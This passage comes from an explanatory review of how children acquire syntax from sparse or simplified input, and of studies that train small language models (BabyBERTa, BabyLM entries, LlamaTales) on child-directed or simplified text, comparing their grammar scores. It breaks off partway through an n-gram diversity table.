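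With only 15 pairs, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The team later reanalysed the data, comparing children of the same age. The original results held up, but most of the effects appeared only in very young children.

Huttenlocher, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2002), in *Language input and child syntax*, found a wider influence in older children. Their first study compared parents and children at home. Children differed a lot in their mastery of sentences with several clauses, and those whose parents used a larger share of such sentences had mastered them better. The number of noun phrases in children's utterances also correlated with the number in their parents' speech. These correlations could also arise because parents and children share genes, or because children who talk in long sentences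 draw longer ones from their parents in reply.

These explanations are less likely for the second study, since teachers aren't related to their pupils. Over a year of preschool, children's syntax grew more in classes where the teacher's speech was more complex. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper at the university where some of the researchers worked, reported that the ability to use complex sentences grew about twice as much in those classes. The children weren't randomly assigned, so those classes may have differed in other ways too.

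These results don't favour the idea that the simplest input is best. Gathercole and Hoff found one study in which children whose mothers used shorter utterances developed syntax faster, but several attempts to replicate it had failed. In other studies, children who heard longer utterances were ahead. But all the mothers spoke more simply than adults do to each other, so some simplification may still help.

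Frequency has a similarly limited role. The words "the" and "of" are among the most common in English, but they are rarely among a child's first. Gathercole and Hoff conclude that the amount of input mostly affects how fast children learn a form, while the order in which they learn different forms depends more on how complex and noticeable the forms are. Very rare forms can be exceptions. American adults often say "Did you eat yet?" where British adults say "Have you eaten yet?", and British children use the present perfect by the age of three, much earlier than American children. Children also need more exposure when a pattern is less clear. They learn grammatical gender early in Spanish, which marks it transparently, but not until after the age of nine in Welsh, where the clues overlap and conflict.

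### Children whom adults rarely address

Most of this research comes from places where adults talk to babies a lot. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made daylong recordings of ten children under three in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour, while the children could overhear about 21 minutes an hour of speech between others. The rate of direct speech didn't rise with age, but it varied over the day, with peaks of nearly four times the usual rate, mostly in the mornings.

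Other small communities have similar rates. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020), by the same team, reports that people addressed children learning Yélî Dnye, on an island off Papua New Guinea, for about 3.1 minutes an hour. For Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru, *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives 3.9 minutes, nearly half of it from other children. The lowest figures come from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of lowland Bolivia, with some estimates around half a minute an hour. These comparisons are rough because studies differ in what they count, but the gaps are large. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites 55 directed utterances an hour for toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan community and 605 for toddlers in Chicago.

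The Tseltal children still babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages. This is less decisive than it sounds, because some of these measures, such as the start of babbling, hardly depend on a child's surroundings, whereas vocabulary does (*Early consonant production in Tseltal and Yélî*, 2021). Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012) found that the amount of speech addressed to Yucatec Mayan children predicted their later vocabulary, while the amount they overheard did not. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, Casillas warns against concluding that directed speech doesn't matter, since its timing and context may matter as well as its amount.

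Much less is known about milestones among the Tsimane'. The best-known result, from *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*, concerns a narrower skill. Tsimane' children and adults scored lower at repeating made-up words than people in earlier studies elsewhere. The researchers thought this might be a lasting effect of hearing little speech directed at them in infancy, though the sample was small and literacy also seemed to play a part.

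### Children who go beyond their input

Children can learn to use a language more accurately than the people they learn it from. *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) describes a deaf boy, called Simon, whose only source of American Sign Language (ASL) was his deaf parents. They had not learned it until their teens and made many mistakes. ASL verbs of motion combine several meaningful parts, such as the path of an object and the way it moves. At seven, Simon produced most of these parts correctly almost 90% of the time, against roughly 70% for his parents. He did about as well as deaf children whose parents had signed from birth. The exception was the handshapes that indicate what kind of object is moving. His parents were least consistent on these, and Simon was behind other children.

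Simon's parents made scattered errors, so the correct form was still usually the most common one. He seems to have picked it out and used it almost everywhere. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, reproduced something like this in the laboratory. They taught people an invented language in which a small extra word, a bit like "the", accompanied nouns at random. Adults who learned a version where the word appeared with 60% of the nouns used it about as often as they had heard it. Many children between five and seven instead adopted a rule, such as always using the word or never using it.

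Adults sometimes make inconsistent input more regular too. In a later experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) gave adults one common form and a growing number of rare alternatives. The more alternatives there were, the more the adults favoured the common form. So learners may make the language more regular when the variation is too complicated to track, and children would reach that point sooner.

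In other cases the input is almost entirely missing. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some of these children invent their own gesture systems, called home sign. Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language* that these systems share many structural properties with ordinary languages, such as regular ways of expressing who did what to whom. The children had no language to copy these properties from. But they do see their families gesture, and home sign remains much more limited than a full sign language.

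A new sign language emerged in Nicaragua within a few decades of home signers coming together. A school for deaf children opened there in the 1970s, and pupils who had used different gestures at home began to develop a shared system. Younger children then learned it from them and made it more systematic. Senghas and Coppola (2001), for example, studied how signers use space to link words, such as making two signs in the same place to show that they concern the same person. Signers from the second wave of pupils who had arrived young did this more consistently than signers from the first wave.

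Dupre regards such cases as compelling evidence that children contribute something of their own. Gathercole and Hoff report two reasons for caution about what that contribution is. If each child had a complete innate grammar, one might expect the first group of children to create the full language, but it took more than one group. Some of the new grammar could also come from the shortcuts people develop when they use any system frequently. Both points seem fair, but neither attributes the change to what the younger pupils saw, because the pupils went beyond it.

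Children also depart from input that is plentiful and consistent. In Kannada, a language of southern India, verbs can carry a particle that always means that someone caused the event. Sentences with both a subject and an object often have this meaning too, but not always, so the particle is the better clue. When Lidz and colleagues (2003) asked three-year-olds to act out sentences with toys, the children went by the number of nouns and ignored the particle. In Mandarin, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that Ted skipped at least one of the two. Mandarin-speaking children take it to mean that Ted ordered neither, as in English, although their parents don't use it that way. On one explanation, children start with the narrower meaning because later evidence can correct it. If they started with the broader meaning in a language like English, no true sentence would show them they were wrong.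 Korean children, given a related kind of ambiguous sentence, don't follow this principle and seem to choose a meaning at random.

### When the first language comes late

How much a child contributes to language learning seems to depend on age. In *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), Newport compared deaf adults who had been signing ASL for at least 30 years. Some had learned it from birth, some on starting school at four to six, and some after the age of twelve. All three groups had mastered basic word order. But the later they had started, the less consistently they used the parts that make up complex signs, even after decades of practice. Simon's parents belonged to the late-exposure group.

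Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) tested whether learning any language late has this effect, or only learning a first language late. They compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned ASL at similar ages in later childhood. One group had been born hearing and had learned to speak before losing their hearing. The other had been deaf from birth and had little access to any language before ASL. The first group was far better at judging ASL grammar. An early language, even a spoken one, had prepared them to learn a signed one. Without an early language, the learning abilities that let Simon surpass his parents apparently don't develop fully or don't last.

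### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's explanation for why children know more than they hear is known as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Dupre sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Children come to know some particular fact about their language.
2. They hear a certain body of speech.
3. They have general learning abilities, which they also use for things other than language.
4. Nobody could learn that fact by applying those abilities to that speech. Something innate must therefore help.
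5. The thing that helps is specific to language.

The conclusion is that children have an innate capacity specifically for language. The usual example is turning "The dog is hungry" into the question "Is the dog hungry?" A child could get this right by moving either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while moving the first gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky argued that children never make the latter mistake, even though many of them will hardly ever have heard a sentence that rules it out, and finding the first "is" seems simpler than analysing clauses.

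Those who reject the first premise say that linguists have misdescribed what children know. Tomasello argues that children begin with partly fixed phrases such as "What does ... ?" and fill in the gap, so they have no general rule about moving verbs. Children's mistakes fit this account quite well. *Crosslinguistic language development*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports error rates of about 2% for questions that used a familiar phrase and 13% for those that didn't, when the words were equally common. With rarer words, the familiar phrase made no difference. The account explains a good deal about two- and three-year-olds. But adults can form questions from sentences with new and arbitrarily long subjects, so children must move beyond fixed phrases at some point, and the same problem arises then.

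Pullum and Scholz (2002) challenged the second premise by searching for the supposedly missing sentences. They found examples such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", in which the speaker moves the main verb past another verb. Legate and Yang (2002) replied that such sentences made up only about 0.05% of the collected speech, and that a child might well miss them.

A rough calculation suggests that children probably hear at least some relevant sentences. At 605 utterances an hour, the Chicago figure, and ten waking hours a day, 0.05% comes to about three relevant sentences a day. At the Yucatec rate of 55 an hour, it would be about 100 a year, if the proportion were the same. The stronger part of Legate and Yang's reply is that a learner who changed a rule on the basis of one sentence in 2,000 might also learn from slips of the tongue, which are at least as common. A child who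 learns from rare evidence therefore needs some way to tell it from errors.

Lasnik and Lidz (2016) raise a different objection, that hearing that the main verb can move doesn't show children that other verbs can't. To learn that, children would seem to need to know which sentences are impossible, and adults rarely tell them. Parents do rephrase some of their children's mistakes, but so unreliably that Marcus (1993) estimated a child would have to say the same wrong sentence 85 times to learn from the responses that it was wrong. Some rules seem particularly hard to learn from correction. No English speaker turns "Anna bought bread and cheese" into "What did Anna buy bread and?", though nobody has told them not to.

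Alternatively, children may treat the absence of a form as evidence against it. If a rule allows two kinds of question but people only use one, a learner may reasonably conclude that the other is wrong. Children don't need corrections from adults to learn this way, but they must hear enough sentences to notice the absence.

Other critics argue that general learning abilities are stronger than the argument assumes. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played eight-month-old babies a stream of made-up three-syllable words without pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was that syllables predicted the next one better within a word than between words. Afterwards the babies could tell these words from new combinations of the same syllables. Finding words is much easier than finding the structure of a clause, though, and Dupre considers it an open question how far such learning extends to syntax.

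The fifth premise is probably the weakest. Several abilities that help with language aren't limited to it. Babies also track statistical patterns in tones and pictures, and other animals can track such patterns too. Children tend to assume that a new word names something they have no word for. This looked like a special aid to learning vocabulary until researchers found a similar ability in a border collie. But nobody has found an obvious counterpart outside language to the rule against questions like "What did Anna buy bread and?" Any innate grammar must also have evolved, and fairly recently, so Chomsky and others have reduced how much they suppose is innate.

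Both sides of the dispute about the fifth premise agree that children bring substantial biases to learning language. They disagree mainly about whether any of those biases are specific to language. Whichever side is right, two learners with different biases can draw different conclusions from the same sentences, so the dispute can remain unresolved here.

### Does it help to start small?

Newport suggested that children may learn language better than adults because they can take in less at once. Gathercole and Hoff summarise this idea, known as "less is more", as saying that the child, rather than the parent, simplifies the input.

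Suppose a sign has three parts and the event it describes has three aspects. A learner who remembers all of them could connect any combination of parts with any combination of aspects. There are seven non-empty combinations of each, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible connections. A child who catches only two parts and two aspects has 3 × 3 = 9 to consider, and one who catches a single part and a single aspect has one. If children mostly catch small pieces, they should find the meaningful parts of a sign more easily, while adults tend to learn whole signs without analysing them. This would explain both Simon and the late learners. However, a child who misses part of a sign might miss the part that matters.

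*Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (Elman, 1993) seemed to show that starting with simple input helps learning. Elman trained small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, to predict the next word in a sentence. The sentences came from an artificial grammar, and some contained relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to remember "boys" across the clause in between. Networks failed when they saw the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when they began with 10,000 simple sentences and then saw a growing share of complex ones.

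Children don't hear only simple sentences at first, so Elman tried a second version. He trained the network on the full mixture throughout, but wiped its memory after every three or four words and gradually lengthened the interval. This worked too. In effect, the network could only learn from short stretches at first, much as Newport had proposed for children.

Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, tried to repeat these results and could not. Their networks trained on the full mixture from the start learned it, and generally did as well as or better than those that started with simple sentences. They suspected that Elman's networks had failed on the full mixture because their connections began too close to zero, which made learning very slow. They also made the language more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which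 verbs, so that dogs might bark but not sing. This increased the advantage of starting with complex sentences, because words on either side of a relative clause now gave clues about each other, which the networks could use to learn the long-distance connection.

Rohde and Plaut argued that such networks don't need simplified input, because they learn short-range patterns first anyway. Training on simple sentences could even do harm, by teaching a network to rely on nearby words, which it later had to unlearn. Their networks were tiny and their grammar artificial, so the result is weak evidence about whether children benefit from a limited memory, but it does remove the main computational support for the idea. It also shows how easily the effect of a technical setting, here the size of the starting weights, can be mistaken for a fact about learning.

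### The same sentences, different learners

The example of "The dog is hungry" makes it possible to say precisely what input contributes. Call the rule that moves the main verb *M* and the rule that moves the first verb *F*. By Bayes' rule, after hearing some sentences *D*, a learner's odds between them are

$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(F)}$$

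The first ratio on the right depends on the input, and the second is the learner's initial bias. If every sentence in *D* is as simple as "Is the dog hungry?", both rules predict it equally well, and the first ratio is 1. Even a million such sentences would leave a learner's odds unchanged, whether it started out 9 to 1 in favour of *M* or 9 to 1 against. A single "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" changes the odds. If such a sentence is 100 times as likely under *M* as under *F* (which could only produce it by a slip), the first learner's odds rise to 900 to 1 and the second's to about 11 to 1, so both now favour the right rule.

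So a learner's biases matter most where the input is silent, and simplified input is silent about a lot. This is why children are a poor guide to what a transformer does with simple text. A child who gets questions right on thin evidence may have relied on a bias that a transformer lacks, and a child can also use what people are pointing at or trying to do. (Researchers have trained networks on transcripts of speech to children, which removes at least the difference in the words.)

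Biases can matter even when the evidence is plentiful. Take the invented language in which an extra word accompanied 60% of nouns. If a language model gives the word a probability *p*, its average training loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

The expected loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it is about 0.67, and rises to about 1.85 at *p* = 0.99. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the variation, as the adults did, while many of the children replaced it with a rule. If the same model always produced its most likely word, it would look completely regular, since 60% is more than half. Its output would then resemble that of a child who always used the word, even though the model had learned the variation and the child had learned a rule.

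## Language models trained on speech to children

If a child and a transformer draw different conclusions from the same sentences, the difference comes from the learner. Researchers can study the effect of the text separately by training two copies of a small transformer on different sentences and keeping everything else fixed. They can't run the same comparison with children, because they can't replace the speech a child hears with text from Wikipedia.

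The child-directed text in these comparisons usually comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, most of them under six. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) reports that English sentences in CHILDES average about six words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia.

### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

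These models are too small to answer questions about grammar. Researchers test them with minimal pairs instead, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one of them grammatical. For example:

- The painter in front of the waiter enjoys.
- The painters in front of the waiter enjoys.

The first sentence is odd, but its verb agrees with its subject. A model that predicts one token at a time gives a sentence *s*, made up of the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, the log probability

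$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Because the two sentences are nearly identical, most other influences on their probability, such as how plausible the scene is, should cancel out.

The standard English test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that humans score roughly 90% on it. A smaller test, Zorro, uses only words that are common in both children's input and text for adults.

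### A tiny model that matched a large one

Zorro came from Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, the study that drew attention to this approach. BabyBERTa is a scaled-down version of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. With about 8 million parameters and 5 million words of speech to children, it scored 80.5%. The original RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters and 30 billion words of training text, scored 81.0%. (On a later version of the test, Hugging Face's *BabyBERTa 2* page gives 80.3% and 82.6%.)

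The largest improvement in BabyBERTa's score came from a detail of the training method. RoBERTa normally has to predict some words that are still visible, which it can do by copying them. Removing this part of the task raised BabyBERTa's score from 56.4% to 80.5%. The text alone does not explain the result, because a model of RoBERTa's original size scored only 59.2% when Huebner and colleagues trained it on the same 5 million words.

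Changing the training text made much less difference. BabyBERTa averaged 77.2% after training on speech to children, 73.0% on a similar amount of Wikipedia, and 79.0% on news articles, most of them rewritten for schoolchildren. The Wikipedia model did worst on pairs involving questions. Questions make up at least 40% of the sentences in the CHILDES text and no more than 1% of those in Wikipedia.

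### Which rule do the models learn for questions?

A good score on minimal pairs doesn't show which rule a model follows. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models form questions by moving the main clause's verb to the front (the hierarchical rule) or by moving whichever verb comes first (the linear rule). Both rules come from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate.

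The researchers trained four-layer transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on about 8.5 million words from CHILDES, leaving out what the children said. Both types predicted new sentences from CHILDES well, and most training runs scored above 90% on most parts of Zorro. The researchers also took statements and made six possible questions from each. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

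The transformers most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which differs from the correct question only in starting with "Has" instead of "Did". The correct question was their second-rarest choice. Children sometimes ask questions like "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", where they move the right verb but also leave it in place. Even if these count as hierarchical, only 27% of the transformers' choices were hierarchical, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the six questions at random.

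A second experiment trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using about 11,000 examples from CHILDES. On ordinary sentences, they almost always began the question with the right word. When the first verb was not the main one, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, but their behavior varied with the auxiliary verbs involved. They usually moved the first verb for some pairs, but for others they usually chose the same verb wherever it stood, or began with a verb that was not in the statement. The linear rule therefore describes their average behavior, and there may be no single rule inside the network for researchers to find.

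The training data probably contained some of the relevant evidence. At five words a sentence, 8.5 million words is 1.7 million sentences. If Legate and Yang's estimate of 0.05% applies, around 850 of them would have favoured the hierarchical rule. This figure is very rough because their estimate came from other transcripts, but it suggests that the evidence was too rare or too indirect for these networks.

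Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, seemed to find the opposite. They pretrained models on 5 million words of CHILDES or 10 million words of Wikipedia. They then trained each model on 100,000 pairs of statements and questions where both rules gave the same answer, and tested it on sentences where the rules gave different answers. At 75 million parameters, the CHILDES model began the question with the right verb 73% of the time and the Wikipedia model 46%. The CHILDES model did better at every size and depth they tried. Models trained on Simple English Wikipedia or general web pages needed 100 million words to get well above 50%, and models trained on ordinary Wikipedia needed a billion.

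The two results are compatible, partly because they answer different questions. Yedetore and colleagues asked whether speech to children is enough for a standard network to learn the rule, while Mueller and Linzen asked whether it works better than other text. A model trained on speech to children can do much better than its counterpart trained on Wikipedia and still choose the wrong verb 27% of the time, an error children rarely make.

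The models also differed. Mueller and Linzen's models processed the whole statement with one stack of layers and wrote the question with another. The best had eight layers in each stack, and accuracy fell to 49% with only two in each. Mueller and Linzen also used nine times as many practice examples, which favoured neither rule but may have helped the models use what they had learned in pretraining. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

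Mueller and Linzen's result is less certain than it looks, because they seem to have pretrained each model only once. Their model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 27%, well below the one trained on 10 million. More text of the same kind shouldn't lower the score that much, so chance or the training settings may have had a large effect.

Adding CHILDES to larger corpora didn't help, whether the corpus was 100 million words of Wikipedia (27% without CHILDES, 20% with it) or of web pages (67% without, 60% with). This weakens the case that findings from models trained on simple text carry over to frontier systems. Speech to children had no visible benefit when it made up about 5% of the training text, and it is presumably a far smaller share of what frontier systems learn from.

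### Matching the corpora more closely

In later, more careful comparisons, the advantage of speech to children mostly shrank or disappeared. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on five corpora of about 29 million words each. Models trained on CHILDES scored 78.3% on Zorro, about the same as those trained on Wikipedia (78.2%) or on conversations GPT-4 wrote for the study (78.5%). Models trained on film and television subtitles scored 81.0%, and those trained on a mixture of sources scored 82.9%. CHILDES was clearly the worst corpus for learning which words have similar meanings.

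The order of the conversations hardly mattered. Models scored 75.6% when the conversations ran from youngest children to oldest, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. This fits Rohde and Plaut's finding that networks don't need to start with simple sentences.

RoBERTa scored 78.5% when trained on the GPT-4 conversations and 58% to 63% when trained on the other four corpora. The training setup may explain part of this gap. Feng and colleagues presented the GPT-4 conversations one at a time but cut the other corpora into blocks of fixed length. The score for CHILDES, 58.4%, is also close to what Huebner and colleagues got from a full-size RoBERTa before they changed its training.

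Padovani and colleagues (2025) looked at a different problem, the vocabulary of the tests. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in their English CHILDES text and five times in the matching Wikipedia text, while "president" occurs 49 times in CHILDES and 1,473 times in Wikipedia. A test that uses either word may favour one model for reasons unrelated to grammar. They wrote two sets of agreement pairs using only words that occur in both corpora. The words in one set ranged from rare to common in CHILDES, and those in the other from rare to common in Wikipedia.

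GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia did better than GPT-2 models trained on equal amounts of CHILDES in English (4.3 million words), French (2.3 million) and German (3.8 million). They did better even on the test set whose words were chosen from CHILDES, scoring 72% against 63% in English, 86% against 78% in French and 83% against 73% in German.

The researchers suspect that repetition is the cause. When the same phrases recur often, a model can do well by memorising which words go together, so it has less need for a general rule. As evidence, they found that word frequency explained more of the behaviour of the less accurate models, but the correlation was only −0.34 and could easily be due to chance. The speech in CHILDES also contains some agreement errors, which may have made the pattern harder to learn.

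The English results of these studies show how much the answer depends on the test:

| Study | Model | Words from CHILDES | Test | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and colleagues | BabyBERTa | 5 million | Zorro | 77% | 73% |
| Mueller and Linzen | Two-stack transformer | 5 million | First word of a question | 73% | 46% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-2 | 29 million | Zorro | 78% | 78% |
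| Feng and colleagues | RoBERTa | 29 million | Zorro | 58% | 61% |
| Padovani and colleagues (2025) | GPT-2 | 4.3 million | Zorro | 76% | 69% |
| Padovani and colleagues (2025) | GPT-2 | 4.3 million | BLiMP | 61% | 61% |
| Padovani and colleagues (2025) | GPT-2 | 4.3 million | Agreement, CHILDES words | 63% | 72% |

(The Wikipedia corpora are about the same size, except that Mueller and Linzen's has 10 million words. Feng and colleagues' includes some Simple English Wikipedia.)

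Models trained on speech to children do best on questions, which are common in that speech, and worst on subject-verb agreement. In six-word sentences, few words usually separate the subject from its verb, so an agreement circuit found in such a model may have developed from very few examples of the harder cases, where the two are far apart.

### Verbs and word order

Simple speech might still help with meaning, even if it doesn't help much with grammar. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) compared CHILDES with conversations between adults, Wikipedia, and the written part of the British National Corpus, which is mostly books, periodicals and television news. Each corpus had 15 million tokens, 10 million of them for training. The two sentences in each test pair differed only in the verb. For example, a model had to prefer "You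 can sit out here by me" to "You can try out here by me".

The researchers also trained models on two damaged versions of each corpus. In one, they replaced many of the words around the verbs with others of the same grammatical type. In the other, they shuffled the words within each sentence. Shuffling did more harm in all four corpora, which suggests that the models relied more on word order than on which words usually appear near a verb. But the replacement changed only 10% of the words in CHILDES, compared with 26% in Wikipedia, so the two kinds of damage are hard to compare directly.

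Shuffling lowered the CHILDES model's accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 92.9% to about 80%. The drop was about the same for conversations between adults, 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for the British National Corpus. Padovani and colleagues conclude that spoken language in general has this advantage, not just speech to children. The differences are small, and sentence length could explain some of them, because shuffling a short sentence can't move any word very far. CHILDES sentences in the study averaged fewer than five words, compared with about 20 in the written corpora.

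A model that had never trained on a sentence in its normal order still chose the right verb 80% of the time, so a high score on verb meaning needn't involve much grammar.

### BabyLM and the difference between less text and simpler text

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of training text rather than restricting its content as TinyStories does. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and can choose their own text. The organisers also supply a 100-million-word corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists its contents as 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults.

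A construction that occurs once in a thousand sentences of ordinary English will appear about a thousand times in a million sentences, but it won't appear in a corpus whose writers never use it, however large the corpus is. A model trained on 10 million words of ordinary English may therefore learn grammar that a model trained on a billion words of simple stories can't.

The competition's results suggest that models can learn common grammar from surprisingly little text. Bazin and colleagues report that the best design they reviewed scored 81% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Some entries in 2025 matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, though not on broader tests of language understanding. Wilcox et al. (2025), a review by the organisers, concluded from the first competition that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of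 text, but not yet by cognitively plausible means.

Other abilities did not appear. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on either 10 million or 50 million words barely beat chance at telling correct questions from incorrect ones. Charpentier and colleagues decided against testing models on some tasks by prompting alone, without further training, because models trained on so little text don't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. They cite earlier evidence that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The 2025 rules allowed a model to process at most a billion words, counting repeats. If that evidence applies here, the limit on quantity could keep induction heads from forming even when the text isn't simplified.

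The share of speech to children in the training text has had no consistent effect. Such speech made up only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's text, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none. Changes to the training task or the model's design have usually helped more.

The 2026 BabyLM competition added a category for models of English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). In the English category with the 100-million-word limit, the best BLiMP score by 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). A later multilingual entry, Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026), used simpler text, made by having a language model summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger model that worked on single characters, this raised the score 11 points above their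 baseline and put the entry first in its category at the time. Other entrants had found that some of the speech to children lowered scores.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Suppose that a test of agreement has 1,000 pairs, and that always matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer on 100 of them. If *d* is the share of pairs on which a wrong rule fails, a model that follows it perfectly scores

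$$\text{score} = 1 - d = 1 - \frac{100}{1000} = 90\%$$

A model without the right rule that got only the 100 difficult pairs wrong would score about 90%, which is close to the human level on BLiMP. A model with the right rule that made a mistake on one pair in ten would get the same score. Scoring the difficult pairs separately would distinguish the two, because the first model would get all of them wrong and the second would get about 90% right.

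How the pairs are built therefore matters a great deal. In an older agreement test, models choose between "laughs" and "laugh" after "The author next to the guard". Both nouns are singular, so the nearest-noun rule gives the right answer. Padovani and colleagues (2025) kept the verb fixed and changed the subject, as in the pair about the painter and the waiter. The nearest noun is then the same in both sentences, so a model that used only that noun would have no basis for preferring either.

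The evidence is mostly behavioural, because few of these studies looked inside their models and none traced a circuit. Yedetore and colleagues say that a good score on their test would not prove a model had learned the right rule, and that researchers should then examine its internal strategy. Bazin and colleagues suggest looking for representations of syntax inside the models, and the 2026 verb study proposes tracking attention heads that follow grammatical structure.

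For the text premise, equal scores are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Before looking for a circuit, a researcher should test the small model on sentences where the plausible rules disagree, and ideally compare it with a copy trained on ordinary text. One such test isn't enough, because another shortcut may pass it. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would handle the painter and the waiter correctly, and would fail only on a sentence such as "The guards think the farmer smiles".

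## How simplified text changes what a language model learns

Speech to children differs from Wikipedia in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference makes a model worse at agreement. Deliberately simplified corpora have the same problem, but researchers control the text, so they can change one kind of simplicity while keeping others roughly constant.

### Five things "simple" can mean

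A text can be simple in vocabulary, using only common words, or in syntax, using short sentences with few nested clauses. It can cover a narrow range of topics. It can be redundant, repeating the same sequences of words so often that the next word is easy to guess. Its concepts can also be simple, with no mention of DNA or negative numbers, for example.

A text can have some of these properties without the others. Tax forms are highly redundant but full of difficult words, while "I think, therefore I am" expresses a hard idea in easy words. TinyStories is simple in all five ways, so any of them might explain a circuit found in a TinyStories model.

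### The same recipe for adult readers

In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) asked whether childlike wording was what allowed such small models to write coherently. They copied the TinyStories recipe, in which each prompt combines a few random words with features such as a twist ending, but used an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the stories. For the children's corpus, LlamaTales-Jr, the prompt called for words that a five-year-old would understand. For the adult corpus, LlamaTales-GRE, named after the American graduate admissions test, it called for fiction suited to college graduates and drew on a harder word list that included "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". In a typical children's story, a squirrel gives a rabbit called Benny a video, while a typical adult story takes place in "the mystical realm of Aethoria".

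The two corpora differ greatly in readability. A common formula, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

LlamaTales-Jr scores 2.2. LlamaTales-GRE scores 9.6, not far below the 10.7 of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages used as ordinary text. The formula uses only word and sentence length, so at best it measures vocabulary and syntax.

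Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model made ten passes over about a billion tokens from one corpus. It then continued 1,000 openings, and Llama 3.1 70B graded the continuations for coherence.

Readability made little difference to how coherently the models wrote. The 33-million-parameter model trained on adult stories continued them about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B did, and models trained on children's stories did similarly well on theirs. Easy wording didn't speed up learning either. The model trained on adult stories scored above 85 out of 100 after one pass through the corpus, while those trained on children's stories started lower and took longer to catch up. Part of this lead may reflect the stories themselves, since the judge gave the adult corpus 94 for coherence and the children's corpora about 90.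 Models of the same sizes trained on FineWeb-Edu did poorly, although that corpus is about as hard to read as the adult stories.

### Counting repeated sequences

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's explanation is redundancy, which they measured with n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and a text is more diverse if more of its n-grams are different. Here are two made-up texts of twelve words each:

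- The itinerant scholar vanished. The itinerant scholar returned. The itinerant scholar lamented.
- The dog ran home. My hat fell off. We ate some soup.

Counting whole words as tokens and ignoring punctuation gives:

| | Scholar text | Dog text |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Different 2-grams | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Different 3-grams | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

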